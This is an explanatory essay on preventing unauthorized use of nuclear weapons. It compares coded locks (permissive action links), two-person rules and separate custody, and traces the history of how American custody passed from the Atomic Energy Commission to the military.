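# Coded Locks or Separate Custody: Two Ways to Prevent Unauthorized Use of Nuclear Weapons

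## What counts as unauthorized use, and three ways to prevent it

Every state with nuclear weapons has had to find a way to prevent anyone from firing one without orders. The two main approaches took shape during the Cold War. The United States came to rely on coded locks, which block the use of a weapon until someone enters a code, backed by rules that nobody handles a weapon alone. The Soviet Union relied for a long time on separate custody, in which one organization held the warheads and another held the missiles or aircraft that would deliver them. Neither country kept strictly to one approach, and the problem outlived the Cold War. *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, a collection kept by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, lists workshops on the subject with non-governmental partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and the United Kingdom, part of a program that continued into 2026.

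Unauthorized use means arming, launching or detonating a nuclear weapon without an order from the person or body entitled to give it. Definitions differ on whose actions count and which ones. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) applies the term to the people who already look after the weapons. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), the current order for the American laboratories and plants that build them, also covers outsiders, and counts theft as unauthorized use even if the thief never sets the weapon off. A government worried about its own officers may therefore want quite different equipment from one worried about terrorists, even if both describe the problem as unauthorized use.

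Accidents are a separate problem. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), a companion order, limits "use control" to acts that are both deliberate and malevolent. It defines malevolence as an intent to cause an unauthorized detonation or to seize control of a weapon, so the term covers an officer who fires without authorization out of patriotism. For accidents, the department limits the chance of a premature detonation in normal conditions to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. Its standards for stopping people who try to set a weapon off are delay times, which are classified.

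### Authority, ability, custody and control

Authority is the right to order a weapon's use, and ability is the physical means to use it. Different people often hold them.

The American president has full authority to order the use of nuclear weapons but cannot personally launch them. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the president carries a card with a code that proves the president's identity to a command center. The command center then sends the launch crews a message containing the codes that unlock the missiles, which the president does not carry, contrary to common belief.

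Submarines show the reverse case, in which crews have the ability to launch without the authority. According to the political scientist Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, the crew of an American missile submarine in the Cold War could have used its weapons even after losing contact with the national leadership, and British Trident crews still had everything they needed to launch when he wrote. Narang argues more broadly that every state hands over this ability at some stage, since somebody has to launch the missile, though states differ over when.

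Custody is physical possession of a weapon and control of access to it. Control in the broader sense is the power to decide whether anyone uses the weapon, and it need not go with possession. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) cites a federal law under which the president may direct civilian agencies to deliver weapons into the Defense Department's custody. The president thus decides who holds the weapons without ever holding them. Arceneaux's *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* describes locks as a way to further separate administrative control of the weapons from physical possession of them. Much of the case for locks rests on that separation, because who possesses a weapon matters less if a distant authority holds the code.

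### Who might use a weapon without an order

The simplest case is a technician, pilot or launch officer who works near a weapon and decides, acting alone, to use it. The United States screens everyone in such jobs for reliability and keeps re-evaluating them, which suggests that it does not consider a clean record at the start enough.

A local commander has more resources, including subordinates in the habit of obeying. Arceneaux distinguishes the commander who deliberately goes around the chain of command from the one who fires without asking because enemy troops are about to overrun the position and capture the weapons. The second is arguably the greater worry, because the situation alone could lead an otherwise reliable commander to fire.

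A group of officers in a coup is harder to classify. *Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Slocombe, 2006), by a former American under secretary of defense, lists "the usurpation of legitimate power" as a danger separate from unauthorized use. Plotters who seize the capital may also seize the proper channels, and an order they send could then look genuine to the people who receive it. The plotters may also want the weapons mainly for the political standing that comes with them. Arceneaux argues that this gives leaders who fear a coup a reason to keep nuclear operations out of their rivals' hands, apart from any fear of a launch.

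An allied host government is another possible unauthorized user. Under NATO arrangements, American custodial units hold weapons for delivery by allied forces and hand them over only on a valid release order. Although the host is a legitimate government that commands its own troops and aircraft, it has no right to decide alone to use these weapons.

A thief or terrorist starts with no right to use a weapon and no access to one, but may have time after a successful theft. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, gives two tenets for physical security: deny unauthorized access, and if that fails, do whatever is necessary to regain control immediately. Anything that slows the thief down therefore helps, because it gives the pursuers more time to recover the weapon.

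A successor state inherits weapons when the state that built them breaks up. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet weapons this way in 1991. Unlike a thief, a successor state has territory, scientists, perhaps years to work on the weapons, and an arguable claim to own them. Whether its use of them would be unauthorized depends on who inherited the authority to use them, which engineers can't settle.

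A reckless order from a lawful leader is not unauthorized use, though many people fear that leader most. American policy gives the president alone the power to order nuclear use. Advisers would normally join an emergency conference, but as Knight-Boyle notes, some might be out of reach, and the president can decline to ask them or ignore what they say. The law of armed conflict still applies to the order, but refusal further down the chain of command would have to be widespread to matter. Five crews of two officers each oversee a squadron of fifty land-based missiles, and two crews' votes are enough to launch, so six of the ten officers could refuse and the missiles would still launch.

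Locks, two-person rules and separate custody do not address the danger of a reckless order from someone entitled to give it, because that order is authorized. The remedy, if there is one, is to change who holds that authority. Arceneaux describes Russian procedure as requiring the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff to act together. In *NC3 Decision Making*, Wellerstein (2019) discusses how concentrated this authority should be in all nine nuclear-armed states. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) notes the oddity that several states choose to concentrate the legal authority to order use, even though two-person rules are common throughout the chain of command.

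### What each measure asks a state to trust

A coded lock is any device in a weapon or its launch system that blocks use until someone enters a code. The American version on a nuclear weapon is the permissive action link, or PAL, and its Soviet and Russian counterpart is the blocking device. A crew can spend years beside a locked weapon without being able to use it. The state has to trust both the device and the code-holder, the person or body that keeps the codes and can release them. Narang writes that the locks' makers have only ever expected them to delay use, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) defines "prevent" as minimizing a possibility, without absolute assurance.

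A two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon or to carry out a critical step alone. In the American version, both people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The state relies on the two not to act improperly together, so the rule probably protects well against a sudden breakdown in one of them, but less well against an improper order from the officer who commands them both.

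Separate custody puts the warheads and the means of delivery in different organizations. Both Cold War powers began by keeping their first weapons out of ordinary military hands. The American custodian was the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency. Slocombe identifies the Soviet custodian as the KGB, while Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, identifies it as the weapons industry. The state relies on rivalry between the two organizations, assuming that people with different chiefs, different careers and perhaps some dislike of each other will not conspire, and that each side would report the other for trying. This method needs no electronics, but the separation ends at mating, when a warhead is joined to its missile or a bomb is loaded on its aircraft, unless the custodians stay with the weapon.

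### Always when ordered, never otherwise

According to the Department of Defense handbook, insiders use the term "always/never rule" for what a state wants from its arsenal. A weapon must go off whenever a proper order comes, and at no other time. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this a dilemma, because much of what helps meet one requirement makes the other harder to meet. Any of the three measures can prevent authorized use if the code does not arrive, the second officer is dead, or a destroyed bridge keeps the custodians from reaching the weapon. The Department of Energy uses the term "denial of authorized use" when someone's unauthorized act keeps a weapon from working, and it requires protection against both this and unauthorized use.

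A missile attack could leave very little time to meet the "always" requirement. According to estimates that Knight-Boyle collects, an American president would have less than ten minutes to decide, the command center could send out the order in about one more, and land-based missiles could fire as little as two minutes after receiving it. A custodian could not fetch a warhead from storage and mate it to a missile in that time. A state that wants to be able to fire within minutes therefore has to mate its weapons in peacetime, which gives their crews most of what a launch requires. A state that is prepared to absorb a first strike and retaliate later can wait to mate them. Narang puts China in this group, based on the open evidence.

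Moving weapons out of central storage protects them from a single strike, but it makes unauthorized use harder to prevent because it leaves the weapons with more people, at the end of longer and more fragile lines of communication. Narang's main example is Pakistan, which appears to keep its weapons unmated and under tight central control in peacetime. If the Indian army mobilized, he expects that batteries of Nasr, a short-range battlefield missile, would receive their warheads and prepare to move toward the front, perhaps with few physical barriers to firing. Their crews would still officially need an order, but they could fire without one at the moment when communications are most likely to fail and commanders are most likely to fear losing their weapons.

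Arceneaux classifies states by this timing. "Delegative" systems give lower-level commanders the ability to fire in peacetime, "conditional" systems early in a crisis, and "assertive" systems only late in one. He places Russia and North Korea in the conditional group and China in the assertive one. Conditional systems may look safest in peacetime, so peacetime arrangements are a poor guide to the risk. Once a weapon is mated and dispersed, distance no longer protects it, and any remaining safeguard against unauthorized launch has to be in the weapon or in the crew.

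### Matching the measures to the users

The entries below give the intended target of each measure, which is a different thing from a record of success.

| Possible user | Coded lock | Two-person rule | Separate custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone operator | Yes | Yes | Yes, until mating |
| Local commander | Yes, if someone higher up holds the codes | Partly | Yes, until mating |
| Officers in a coup | Yes, if the code-holder is outside the plot | No | Yes, if the custodians are outside the plot |
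| Allied host government | Yes | No | Yes, if the owner's own troops hold the warheads |
| Thief or terrorist | Yes, as a delay, if the lock is in the weapon itself | Only against inside help | No |
| Successor state | As a delay | No | Only if the custodians stay loyal to the old state |
| Lawful leader giving a reckless order | No | No | No |

Separate custody is rated "no" for theft because a stolen warhead is dangerous even without its missile. Good guards at the storage site matter a great deal against theft, but they would under any arrangement.

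Opinion is divided on whether a state with good locks still needs separate custody. Some hold that locks can replace it. Slocombe describes something close to this as the American concept, in which the military gained physical possession of the weapons and elaborate systems offset the risk by making them very difficult, in some cases physically impossible, to use without a "key" that only political authorities can supply. On this view, custody was only ever a means to control, and a lock provides control more quickly and still provides it after the warhead is mated to its delivery system.

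The opposing position is that locks cannot replace separate custody. A lock only delays someone who has the weapon, and possession gives that person time to defeat the lock. A lock also shifts trust to the code-holder, who may be the first person a coup removes or captures.

Others would say that the two measures guard against different people, so neither can replace the other. A lock is most useful when a crew has lost contact with the capital and has a missile with its warhead already attached. By then, separate custody has usually ended. Separate custody is most useful against people senior enough to obtain the codes, because a rival organization that still holds the warheads can refuse to release them. Anyone who wants both measures has to argue that the danger from senior people is serious enough to justify a slower response in a war.

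## How coded locks and two-person rules work

The American government keeps the design of its coded locks classified, so outsiders know much more about what the locks are for than about what is inside them. Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher who never held a clearance, studied the locks through extensive library research and several freedom-of-information requests. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Bellovin (2004) admitted that he still knew nothing definite about how they work, but he had learned enough to suggest what a good one has to do.

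### Blocking a path that every use must take

Bellovin advises placing the lock on something that every weapon of a given class needs in order to detonate, no matter who gives the command or how the weapon travels to its target. A lock on a part that an unauthorized user could do without would give no protection. Electrical energy is the obvious candidate, and Bellovin thinks, from hints in several sources, that the locks probably work by keeping it from the detonators. This choice also leaves engineers with less to get right, because they can analyze one self-contained module very closely without having to prove that every cable and control box around it is trustworthy.

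The code must also be kept outside the device. Anyone who steals a weapon gets its lock too, perhaps with months to study it. If the lock checked each entry against a stored copy of the code, the thief would have that copy as well. Designers can instead encrypt something the weapon needs, leave only the encrypted version inside, and make the code the key that decrypts it. Someone who takes the device apart then learns how it works but not how to arm the weapon. Bellovin considers several versions of this idea, with encrypted signals, software or timing data, but found no published evidence for the timing version.

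A lock built this way relies only on keeping its code secret, which matters because designs tend to become known. William Stevens spent three decades at Sandia, the American laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001) recalls worrying in about 1961 about how much circuit detail Sandia was putting into manuals and training courses for the military. In an appendix to a laboratory report, he examined the manuals for two thermonuclear weapons, including how many copies were to be distributed. Each extra copy weakens a lock that relies on keeping its design secret.

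Bellovin took these criteria mainly from papers on safety devices, which the government discusses more openly than locks. The same laboratories built both, so it is reasonable to expect the locks to follow the same logic, but this is an inference.

### Locks stop people, and strong links stop accidents

The safety device most like a lock is the strong link, a gateway in the barrier around the parts needed for detonation. It blocks electrical energy until it receives a particular pattern of long and short pulses, and any other pattern makes it jam in the safe position. According to the Department of Defense, each weapon typically has two strong links with different patterns. A person has to enter one pattern, which must not be stored in the weapon. The other usually comes from sensors that detect the weapon's expected flight. Near the strong links, designers put a weak link, a part that the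 weapon needs to detonate but that fails early in a fire or crash, disabling the weapon before a strong link can fail. An accident must have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear detonation.

The pattern resembles a lock's code, but Bellovin points out that it is not even classified. Designers chose its 24 bits because no conceivable accident is likely to produce them. The pattern is therefore excellent protection against accidents, but does very little to stop a person who knows it. The coded lock is meant to stop that person, so its code has to be secret.

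The American lock began as a safety device. In the late 1950s Sandia was fitting warheads with sensors that prevented arming until the warhead experienced the conditions of its delivery, such as a missile's acceleration. Soldiers place demolition munitions by hand, so there is no flight for a sensor to detect. According to Stevens, a Sandia engineer named Don Wilkes had invented a switch that could sit inside the weapon and close when it received a series of pulses from outside, as a substitute for flight. Stevens calls this "a code, but not in a cryptographic sense". Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos laboratory, who had just toured NATO bases with a congressional committee worried about custody, realized that the same switch could control who used a weapon.

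Sandia has nevertheless kept safety and use control apart ever since, in separate hardware and parts of the organization. Stevens explains that a safety switch should close as late as possible, ideally after the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target, whereas a lock should open as soon as a valid authorization arrives, so that the force is ready. A single switch therefore could not do both jobs well.

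Stevens's best example is the B61-5 bomb, which NATO aircraft carried on alert. The aging F-4 fighter had no equipment for sending the human-intent pattern in flight. Stevens wanted the ground crew to send it when they entered the code for the lock, which he understood to be the latest practical moment. The Air Force chose not to use the safety device that depended on the pattern. The bombs therefore stood alert with coded locks but without one of their two detonation safety features, which left them with less protection against a crash than their designers intended.

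### From combination locks to twelve-digit codes

The simplest American locks were mechanical, with a five-digit combination. The Army used them on demolition munitions, artillery shells and the Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles. Bellovin reports that half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks in 1981, almost twenty years after the order to install PALs in Europe.

Electromechanical switches came next, and declassified material describes three categories of them. Category A, on the warhead of the Pershing missile, accepted a single four-digit code. Stevens notes that crews had to operate it on the ground before they could commit the missile to its target. Category B also used a single four-digit code but worked with a controller in an aircraft's cockpit. This improved control because a bomb could in principle stay locked after takeoff.

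Category D PALs were designed for the Lance missile and later fitted to some bombs and artillery shells. They accepted six different six-digit codes, any one of which would permit arming. Having several codes allows a commander to unlock one group of weapons and leave the rest locked. Bellovin says PALs also accept codes for other purposes, such as testing the lock, disarming the weapon or changing the code.

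The evidence for the remaining categories is weaker. Secondary accounts describe a category C, with six-digit codes and a limited number of tries, and a category F, with twelve-digit codes. Category C may have been only a late form of category B. Bellovin confirms that recent codes have six or twelve digits, that a weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong codes, and that the newest model contains a microprocessor. The public does not know how many tries a weapon allows or what exactly happens inside it when they run out.

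A calculation with invented figures shows why designers wanted longer codes and fewer tries. Suppose codes are random, entering one takes ten seconds, and a lock with limited tries allows five. The calculation deals only with guessing.

| Code length | Time to try every code, with no limit | Chance of a correct guess in five tries |
|---|---|---|
| Four digits | About 28 hours | 1 in 2,000 |
| Six digits | About 116 days | 1 in 200,000 |
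| Twelve digits | About 317,000 years | 1 in 200 billion |

A four-digit lock with no limit on tries therefore delays someone guessing the code by about a day, which is useful only if troops are already looking for the weapon. Limiting the tries helps far more than adding two digits, because extra time then doesn't help the person guessing. Having several valid codes is more convenient but makes guessing easier. If a six-digit lock has six valid codes, as in category D, five guesses have about a 1 in 33,000 chance of success, six times the chance with a single valid code.

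Limiting the number of tries also makes the weapon less certain to work when ordered. A frightened soldier may use up tries by copying the code wrongly, and a saboteur can disable the weapon by entering wrong codes until the tries run out. Longer codes make copying errors more likely.

Two other systems, each fitted to only some American weapons, can disable a warhead without anyone entering wrong codes. The Department of Defense describes a command disablement system that lets people deliberately make a warhead inoperable without violence, for example if they expect to lose it. An active protection system senses an attempt to reach critical components and automatically destroys or damages them.

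The 1962 presidential order to fit locks to weapons in Europe also required the laboratories to develop mechanisms by which a weapon would destroy itself if someone tampered with the lock. According to Stevens, engineers completed the advanced projects by mid-1965 and then shelved the technology until a customer appeared. They had worked without a performance specification because nobody had defined which threats the equipment should meet or how it should respond. A thief's skill and available time are much harder to estimate than the frequency of aircraft crashes, which safety engineers can calculate.

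### How a code reaches the weapon

A lock's code is set in the weapon and also held by someone who can release it. Technicians have to change both copies from time to time so that a leaked code eventually stops working. Crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota change the launch codes of Minuteman III missiles every year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They have to visit the launch facilities, and opening a site, changing the code and closing the site takes up to twenty hours. Changing a code is useless if the new one is easy to guess. Bellovin repeats an account, which the Air Force disputes, that the Minuteman code was once all zeros.

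The code must then get from the code-holder to the crew, possibly during a war. Sending it only at the last moment keeps it away from the crew until then, but relies on communications an enemy will be trying to destroy. Storing it near the weapon reduces that reliance but makes it easier for the crew to get the code without authorization. Bellovin finds that the United States compromises by keeping encrypted codes at air bases. He suggests that a release message could carry the key that decrypts them, although he can't confirm that it does.

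The channel limits how much a message can carry. Bellovin gives a rate of one bit per minute for extremely low frequency radio, which reaches submerged submarines. A twelve-digit number contains about 40 bits, so it would take about 40 minutes to arrive at that rate, even with nothing else in the message.

A release uses two kinds of code, which popular accounts often confuse. People check an authentication code to confirm that an order is genuine, while a device checks the unlocking code that operates the lock. The president's card carries only an authentication code, and the crews authenticate the order before they use the unlocking code.

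The distinction makes some well-known mishaps less alarming. Bellovin notes that President Carter's codes once went to the cleaners with his clothes, and that the FBI accidentally took President Reagan's after he was shot. Someone who found the codes might have tried to impersonate the president but could not have unlocked a weapon with them.

In strategic forces, the lock is often in the launch system rather than the warhead. The Department of Defense states that crews of land-based missiles, submarines and heavy bombers need a code from outside before they can use their weapons. For missiles the code permits launch, and for bombers it works through a circuit that comes before arming. A lock on the launch system guards against unauthorized use by the crew, but does much less against a thief who removes the warhead from its missile.

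Stevens recounts that two Sandia engineers, Don Cotter and Leon Smith, went to Europe to help officers devise the first system for managing and releasing PAL codes. The demonstration set that Sandia's engineers carried on flights to Washington weighed about 25 pounds, including its control boxes and battery packs. A crew needs a charged battery as well as a valid order and the right code, and when the batteries and chargers later became unreliable, Sandia had to send out two more engineers.

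### Two people at every step

A coded lock protects a weapon only while it is locked and in place, but technicians sometimes have to open a weapon, and couriers have to carry code materials. The two-person rule covers the times when someone has legitimate access and could misuse it.

In storage, the two-person rule applies before anyone touches a weapon. The Department of Defense restricts entry to certain areas to people with a strict need to be there, and even they cannot go in alone to check a serial number while a colleague waits outside. Locks can also require two people. Some mechanical locks divided the combination between two people so that neither could open the lock alone, and threshold authorization applies a similar idea in modern cryptography.

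Maintenance is harder to safeguard because the work may involve the parts that protect the weapon. A second person adds no protection unless they can tell a normal repair from tampering. To shorten the time during which people are the only safeguard, the laboratories and plants install use-control features as early as practical in a weapon's assembly and remove them as late as practical in its disassembly.

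The best-known example of the two-person rule is the Minuteman missile crew. In the Cold War procedure described by the National Park Service, an emergency message arrived by radio, and both officers had to agree that it was authentic before going further. They then opened a safe containing two launch keys, which had two locks so that neither officer could open it alone, and put the keys in their consoles. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*, the commander called out codes to verify the message and the deputy repeated them. Then both turned their keys at the same moment. The switches were twelve feet apart, too far for one person to reach both.

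A successful key turn sends the missiles only one of the two votes they need to launch. The second vote could come from another launch control center or, as the National Park Service adds in its account of the Delta One launch center, from an airborne command post. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, the crew now turns a key and three other switches together, which requires both crew members to use both hands.

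The voting also lets several launch centers override one that tries to block an authorized launch. The designers were evidently as worried about a crew that would not fire as about one that fired on its own.

An unauthorized launch would therefore require at least four officers in two places to cooperate, or two officers and whoever controls the airborne post. Suppose, again for illustration, that one officer in 10,000 would turn a key without an order on a given day, and that each decides independently. The chance that both members of a particular crew would do it is one in 100 million, and for two particular crews it is one in ten million billion. Strong links rely on the same multiplication. If two independent devices each fail in fewer than one in a thousand accidents, both will fail in fewer than one in a million, which meets the requirement.

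But officers do not decide independently. They can talk to each other, they hear the same news, and they obey the same commander. If one comes to believe that war has begun and headquarters is gone, the other has probably had the same evidence. A military service also trains its officers to be as alike as possible, whereas engineers can make two strong links different enough that one flaw is unlikely to affect both. The multiplied figures therefore greatly understate the risk of a conspiracy or a shared mistake.

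The lock is the better protection against a conspiracy among the crews, because four willing officers still lack the launch code. If someone else has obtained the code, the crews are the better protection, because that person still needs them to turn the keys. Neither measure prevents a launch if the crews conspire with the code-holder.

### Did the locks lead to public-key cryptography?

According to one unusual claim, the 1962 order led the National Security Agency, the American code-making and code-breaking agency, to invent public-key cryptography, which now protects online banking. In older systems both parties share one secret key, whereas public-key cryptography uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. A related technique, the digital signature, lets the holder of a private key sign a message so that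 anyone can check the signature but nobody else can produce it. This is useful for nuclear command because a device that checks signatures needs only the public key, so a thief who took it apart would find nothing with which to forge an order.

The usual history of public-key cryptography does not mention nuclear weapons. In the article *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner, a member of the NSA's history center, credits the idea to Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who published it in 1976, and to three British government cryptographers, who had secretly developed it a few years earlier.

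The rival claim comes from a 1993 colloquium honoring Gus Simmons, a Sandia cryptographer retiring after a career spent largely on use control. Simmons said that he had learned of public-key cryptography from a column in *Scientific American*. About five minutes later, by Bellovin's account, Jim Frazer, a retired chief cryptographer of the NSA, said that the 1962 order was the basis for the agency's invention of public-key cryptography in the 1960s, and Simmons agreed. Bellovin (1993) immediately wondered why Simmons, who knew the order well enough to supply its number, hadn't known about the invention.

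A colleague of Bellovin's then asked the Kennedy Library for the order and the memorandum behind it, by the president's science adviser Jerome Wiesner. Some passages were still censored, and the rest had no obvious connection to public-key cryptography. Bellovin focused on one uncensored phrase, which said that the equipment would "certainly deter unauthorized use" by the forces holding the weapons. He reasoned that a lock prevents use rather than deterring it, because deterrence relies on people's fear of being found out, and that a digital signature would show afterwards who had given an order. Peterson (2013), in *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, reports a lecture in which Bellovin still suspected that this was the origin of public-key cryptography.

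One verb is weak evidence for that conclusion, since Wiesner may have meant only that soldiers would not bother trying to use a weapon they could not unlock. The other support is equally weak. Peterson cites a claim by Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, that the agency had the technique a decade before Diffie and Hellman, but Inman gave no evidence for it. As evidence against the claim, Bomgardner describes an internal NSA memorandum of October 1976 that assessed the damage from Diffie and Hellman's work. Its author traced the method to a secret British paper of 1974, and Bomgardner mentions no earlier American discovery. An invention made for nuclear command might have been too secret for the memorandum's author to know about, but secrecy would explain the absence of almost any evidence.

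The locks do not seem to have needed public-key cryptography. Bellovin found no sign of it in any deployed PAL, and no known public-key system is secure with keys of only six or twelve digits. A public-key prototype built in the late 1980s never entered service. He guesses, more narrowly, that the need to authenticate release orders led the NSA to digital signatures, which the British had not invented, but he had found nothing conclusive to support that either.

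## The case for locks: how the United States gave up separate custody

In 1946 a civilian agency held the United States' atomic bombs, and the military flew the bombers. By the end of March 1967 the agency had handed over every finished weapon to the military, and coded locks were spreading through the weapons deployed abroad. This history is the best available evidence for the view that a lock can replace separate custody. On that view, a custodian's main job is to withhold something the crew needs until a proper order arrives, and a code can serve as the thing withheld.

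### How custody passed to the military

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of atomic weapons to the Atomic Energy Commission, a board of five full-time civilians, but allowed the president to transfer weapons to the armed forces. According to the US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), the Act's supporters wanted scientists to cooperate with the program and thought that such a destructive force belonged with civilians who answered directly to the president.

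The armed forces began asking for the weapons almost at once. When the two sides met in New Mexico in May 1948, Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, argued that such complicated weapons should stay with the commission's technically qualified civilians, since soldiers could not learn to see what improvements the weapons needed. General Kenneth Nichols, who led the military's atomic weapons organization, presented the armed forces' case the next day. He then wrote a draft memorandum calling for a single chain of command from the president to the units that would fight, because a function controlled by two masters could fail through simple confusion. He added that crews needed to know a weapon thoroughly before they could rely on it. President Truman refused the transfer in July 1948, a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. By then, American bombers had gone to Europe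 without their bombs, which remained in the United States.

The refusal left legal custody with the commission, but soldiers did more and more of the work. At one storage site around 1950, eleven commission employees served alongside about 500 military personnel, who inspected, maintained and guarded the weapons. The following year, at least one member of the commission thought its custody "an empty concept".

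The early bombs could not produce a nuclear explosion without a removable nuclear capsule. The commission could therefore give up custody in steps, first letting the rest of a bomb go overseas while it kept the capsule.

| Date | What passed to the military | What the commission still held |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Non-nuclear parts of some bombs, for bases abroad and aircraft carriers | Every capsule |
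| 1951 | A small number of capsules, sent to Guam | Nearly all capsules |
| 1953 | Capsules to match the parts on carriers and on bases where Washington could decide alone | The rest |
| 1955 | Weapons of up to 600 kilotons at military bases | Larger weapons at those bases, and the central stores |
| 1959 | All weapons at military bases, about 82 percent of the stockpile | A central reserve |
| 1966 | All but 1,800 weapons | About 6 percent of the stockpile |
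| 1967 | Every finished weapon | None |

*The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a study for the Pentagon (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), concluded that officials at first defended civilian custody rigidly, then relaxed it "with surprising speed" as operational needs and the Soviet threat grew.

The period of split custody, from 1955 to 1957, shows how separate custody can make a force less ready. President Eisenhower decided in August 1955 that the commission should keep custody of weapons above 600 kilotons, roughly forty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, even after the weapons moved to military bases. The commission posted small detachments there, and nobody could insert a capsule unless a custodian approved and was present. Within six months the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were complaining that this slowed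 their units down. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, said that if a commander had to evacuate a base on warning of attack, the bombers could carry only incomplete weapons and would have to land again before they could strike. He also thought that a civilian's presence on a ship might reveal to an enemy what was on board.

Eisenhower's officials responded to these complaints by weakening the custodian's role. Under a procedure Eisenhower approved in April 1956, custodians would hand over all finished weapons automatically if one of several senior commanders declared a defense emergency, without a separate decision by the president. The commission then began appointing military officers as its custodians, and from February 1957 it did so at every base and ship holding the large weapons. The commander of a bomber base could now be the custodian of the bombs his own crews would drop.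 The weapons were still legally in separate custody, but the arrangement no longer relied on two organizations watching each other.

In 1959 Eisenhower transferred everything at the bases to the military, leaving the commission only a central reserve. A revised procedure of March 1960 set out how the military would get the reserve in an emergency. The commission gave its custodians a code word, and the Defense Department gave the same word to the Joint Chiefs. When a site commander presented a signed certificate bearing the word, the custodian had to release the weapons immediately. By then the custodian's main task in a crisis was to check a code, which a device can do. The case for replacing such a custodian with a lock is very strong, but it is much weaker if the custodian has the standing to question an order.

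The last transfer was not disputed. Glenn Seaborg, the commission's chairman, proposed it himself in July 1966 because his staff were duplicating work at eight military sites. Ending the arrangement would cut 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. The US Department of Defense history also gives a larger reason. Warheads were now on missiles in silos and submarines and on aircraft on alert, and the time for decisions had shrunk from hours to minutes, so civilian custody of those weapons would have seriously weakened the deterrent.

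### Weapons on allied runways

The case for locks began in Europe, where the United States kept warheads separate from the foreign air forces and armies that would use them. In December 1957 the NATO governments agreed to build up stocks of American warheads for allied forces to use in a war. American detachments would keep custody. NATO's military headquarters defined custody as enough control that someone would have to use force to get a weapon without authorization, but did not specify how much force.

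The detachments had more control over weapons that did not have to be ready at short notice. They could keep the warhead in storage. If a crisis required mating it to its delivery vehicle, they could hold back the capsule or, in newer designs without a removable capsule, an arming plug that the weapon needed to detonate. These measures were harder to use with forces on short alert. In early 1960 the NATO commander kept two aircraft in each of certain allied squadrons ready to leave within fifteen minutes, some with the bombs already attached. According to the Defense Department, removing a vital part from the Thor and Jupiter missiles would have delayed a launch too long and might have made the system less safe. American control of a launch therefore depended on an intergovernmental agreement and on an American officer who held one of two keys.

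The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, had a legal duty to oversee these arrangements. Its members disagreed about when custody ended. Senator Clinton Anderson thought the United States gave up exclusive custody as soon as it loaded a bomb on an allied aircraft. Representative Chet Holifield was prepared to accept a guarded aircraft on the ground, but thought custody clearly ended at takeoff. The State and Defense Departments maintained that custody continued even after takeoff if the flight followed strict rules.

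Holifield led a group from the committee around the NATO bases in November and December 1960. In their report, they accused the Defense Department of violating the intent of the law and breaking a promise to Congress. In 1958 officials had promised Congress separate custody, with nuclear components kept apart from the aircraft and missiles. Two years later complete weapons were on alert aircraft, and the committee had found out afterward. The group recommended permissive action links on all weapons in NATO Europe.

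Holifield described his worries more freely in a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962). He said that custody had, for practical purposes, passed to friendly nations and that the Americans had "just a token custody". He feared sabotage and espionage where governments were unstable, as well as what he called "a Colonel's Revolt", in which local officers would seize the weapons. He had just read that gunmen had put seven bullets through the French president's car. He liked the idea of an electronic device with a master control held by Americans because it would still work if the allied base changed sides.

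### Whether a lock answers the threat of seizure

Marvin Stern, a Pentagon research official, proposed fitting weapons with an "interlock" that would prevent them from being triggered until someone used a key. A mechanical version could be ready fairly soon and would help against unauthorized use, but it would not stop commanders in the field from firing too early. An electronic version could stop them, but it was years away. The President and the Bomb's *Atomic Stockpiles Memorandum* (2018), an entry in an online library of documents on nuclear command, adds that the electronic version was also attractive because a distant authority, possibly the president in person, might operate it remotely. The main objection to locks came from a government lawyer in July 1961, after Stern had made his proposal.

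John Pender reviewed the idea for the State Department's legal adviser and was not fully persuaded, according to a 2020 summary reprinted by OpEdNews. The summary came from the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains declassified records. Pender wrote that the device could "not preclude seizure of, or unauthorized access to, the weapon", and so might not settle the dispute with the Joint Committee.

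Pender was right about the law. The Atomic Energy Act forbade a foreign government to possess an American weapon, and a locked bomb under an allied aircraft is as much in the ally's possession as an unlocked one. The objection also has practical force, because someone who seizes a locked weapon can still hold it for ransom, study it, or keep it for the nuclear material. A custodian who keeps the warhead under guard in a separate place prevents all of that.

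Pender gave most of the answer in the same sentence, when he conceded that the device would probably remove the main motive for seizure. A colonel who wants to fire a weapon immediately gains nothing by seizing one he cannot fire. The answer is much weaker for a government that can wait, or for people who want the weapon for something other than firing it.

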